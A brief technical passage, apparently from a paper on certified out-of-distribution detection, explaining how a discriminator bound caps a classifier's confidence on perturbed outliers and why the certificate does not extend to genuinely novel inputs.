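The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. With ten classes, if the certificate shows that $r(x)$ is at most 0.2 for every permitted version of an outlier, the top probability is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if the classifier is completely confident. The discriminator still has to give ID inputs higher values, which becomes harder as the permitted changes grow.

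A certificate of this kind covers only small changes to the outliers it was calculated for. A photograph of a new kind of object usually differs from all those outliers by far more than $\epsilon$, so the certificate places no limit on the photograph's score.
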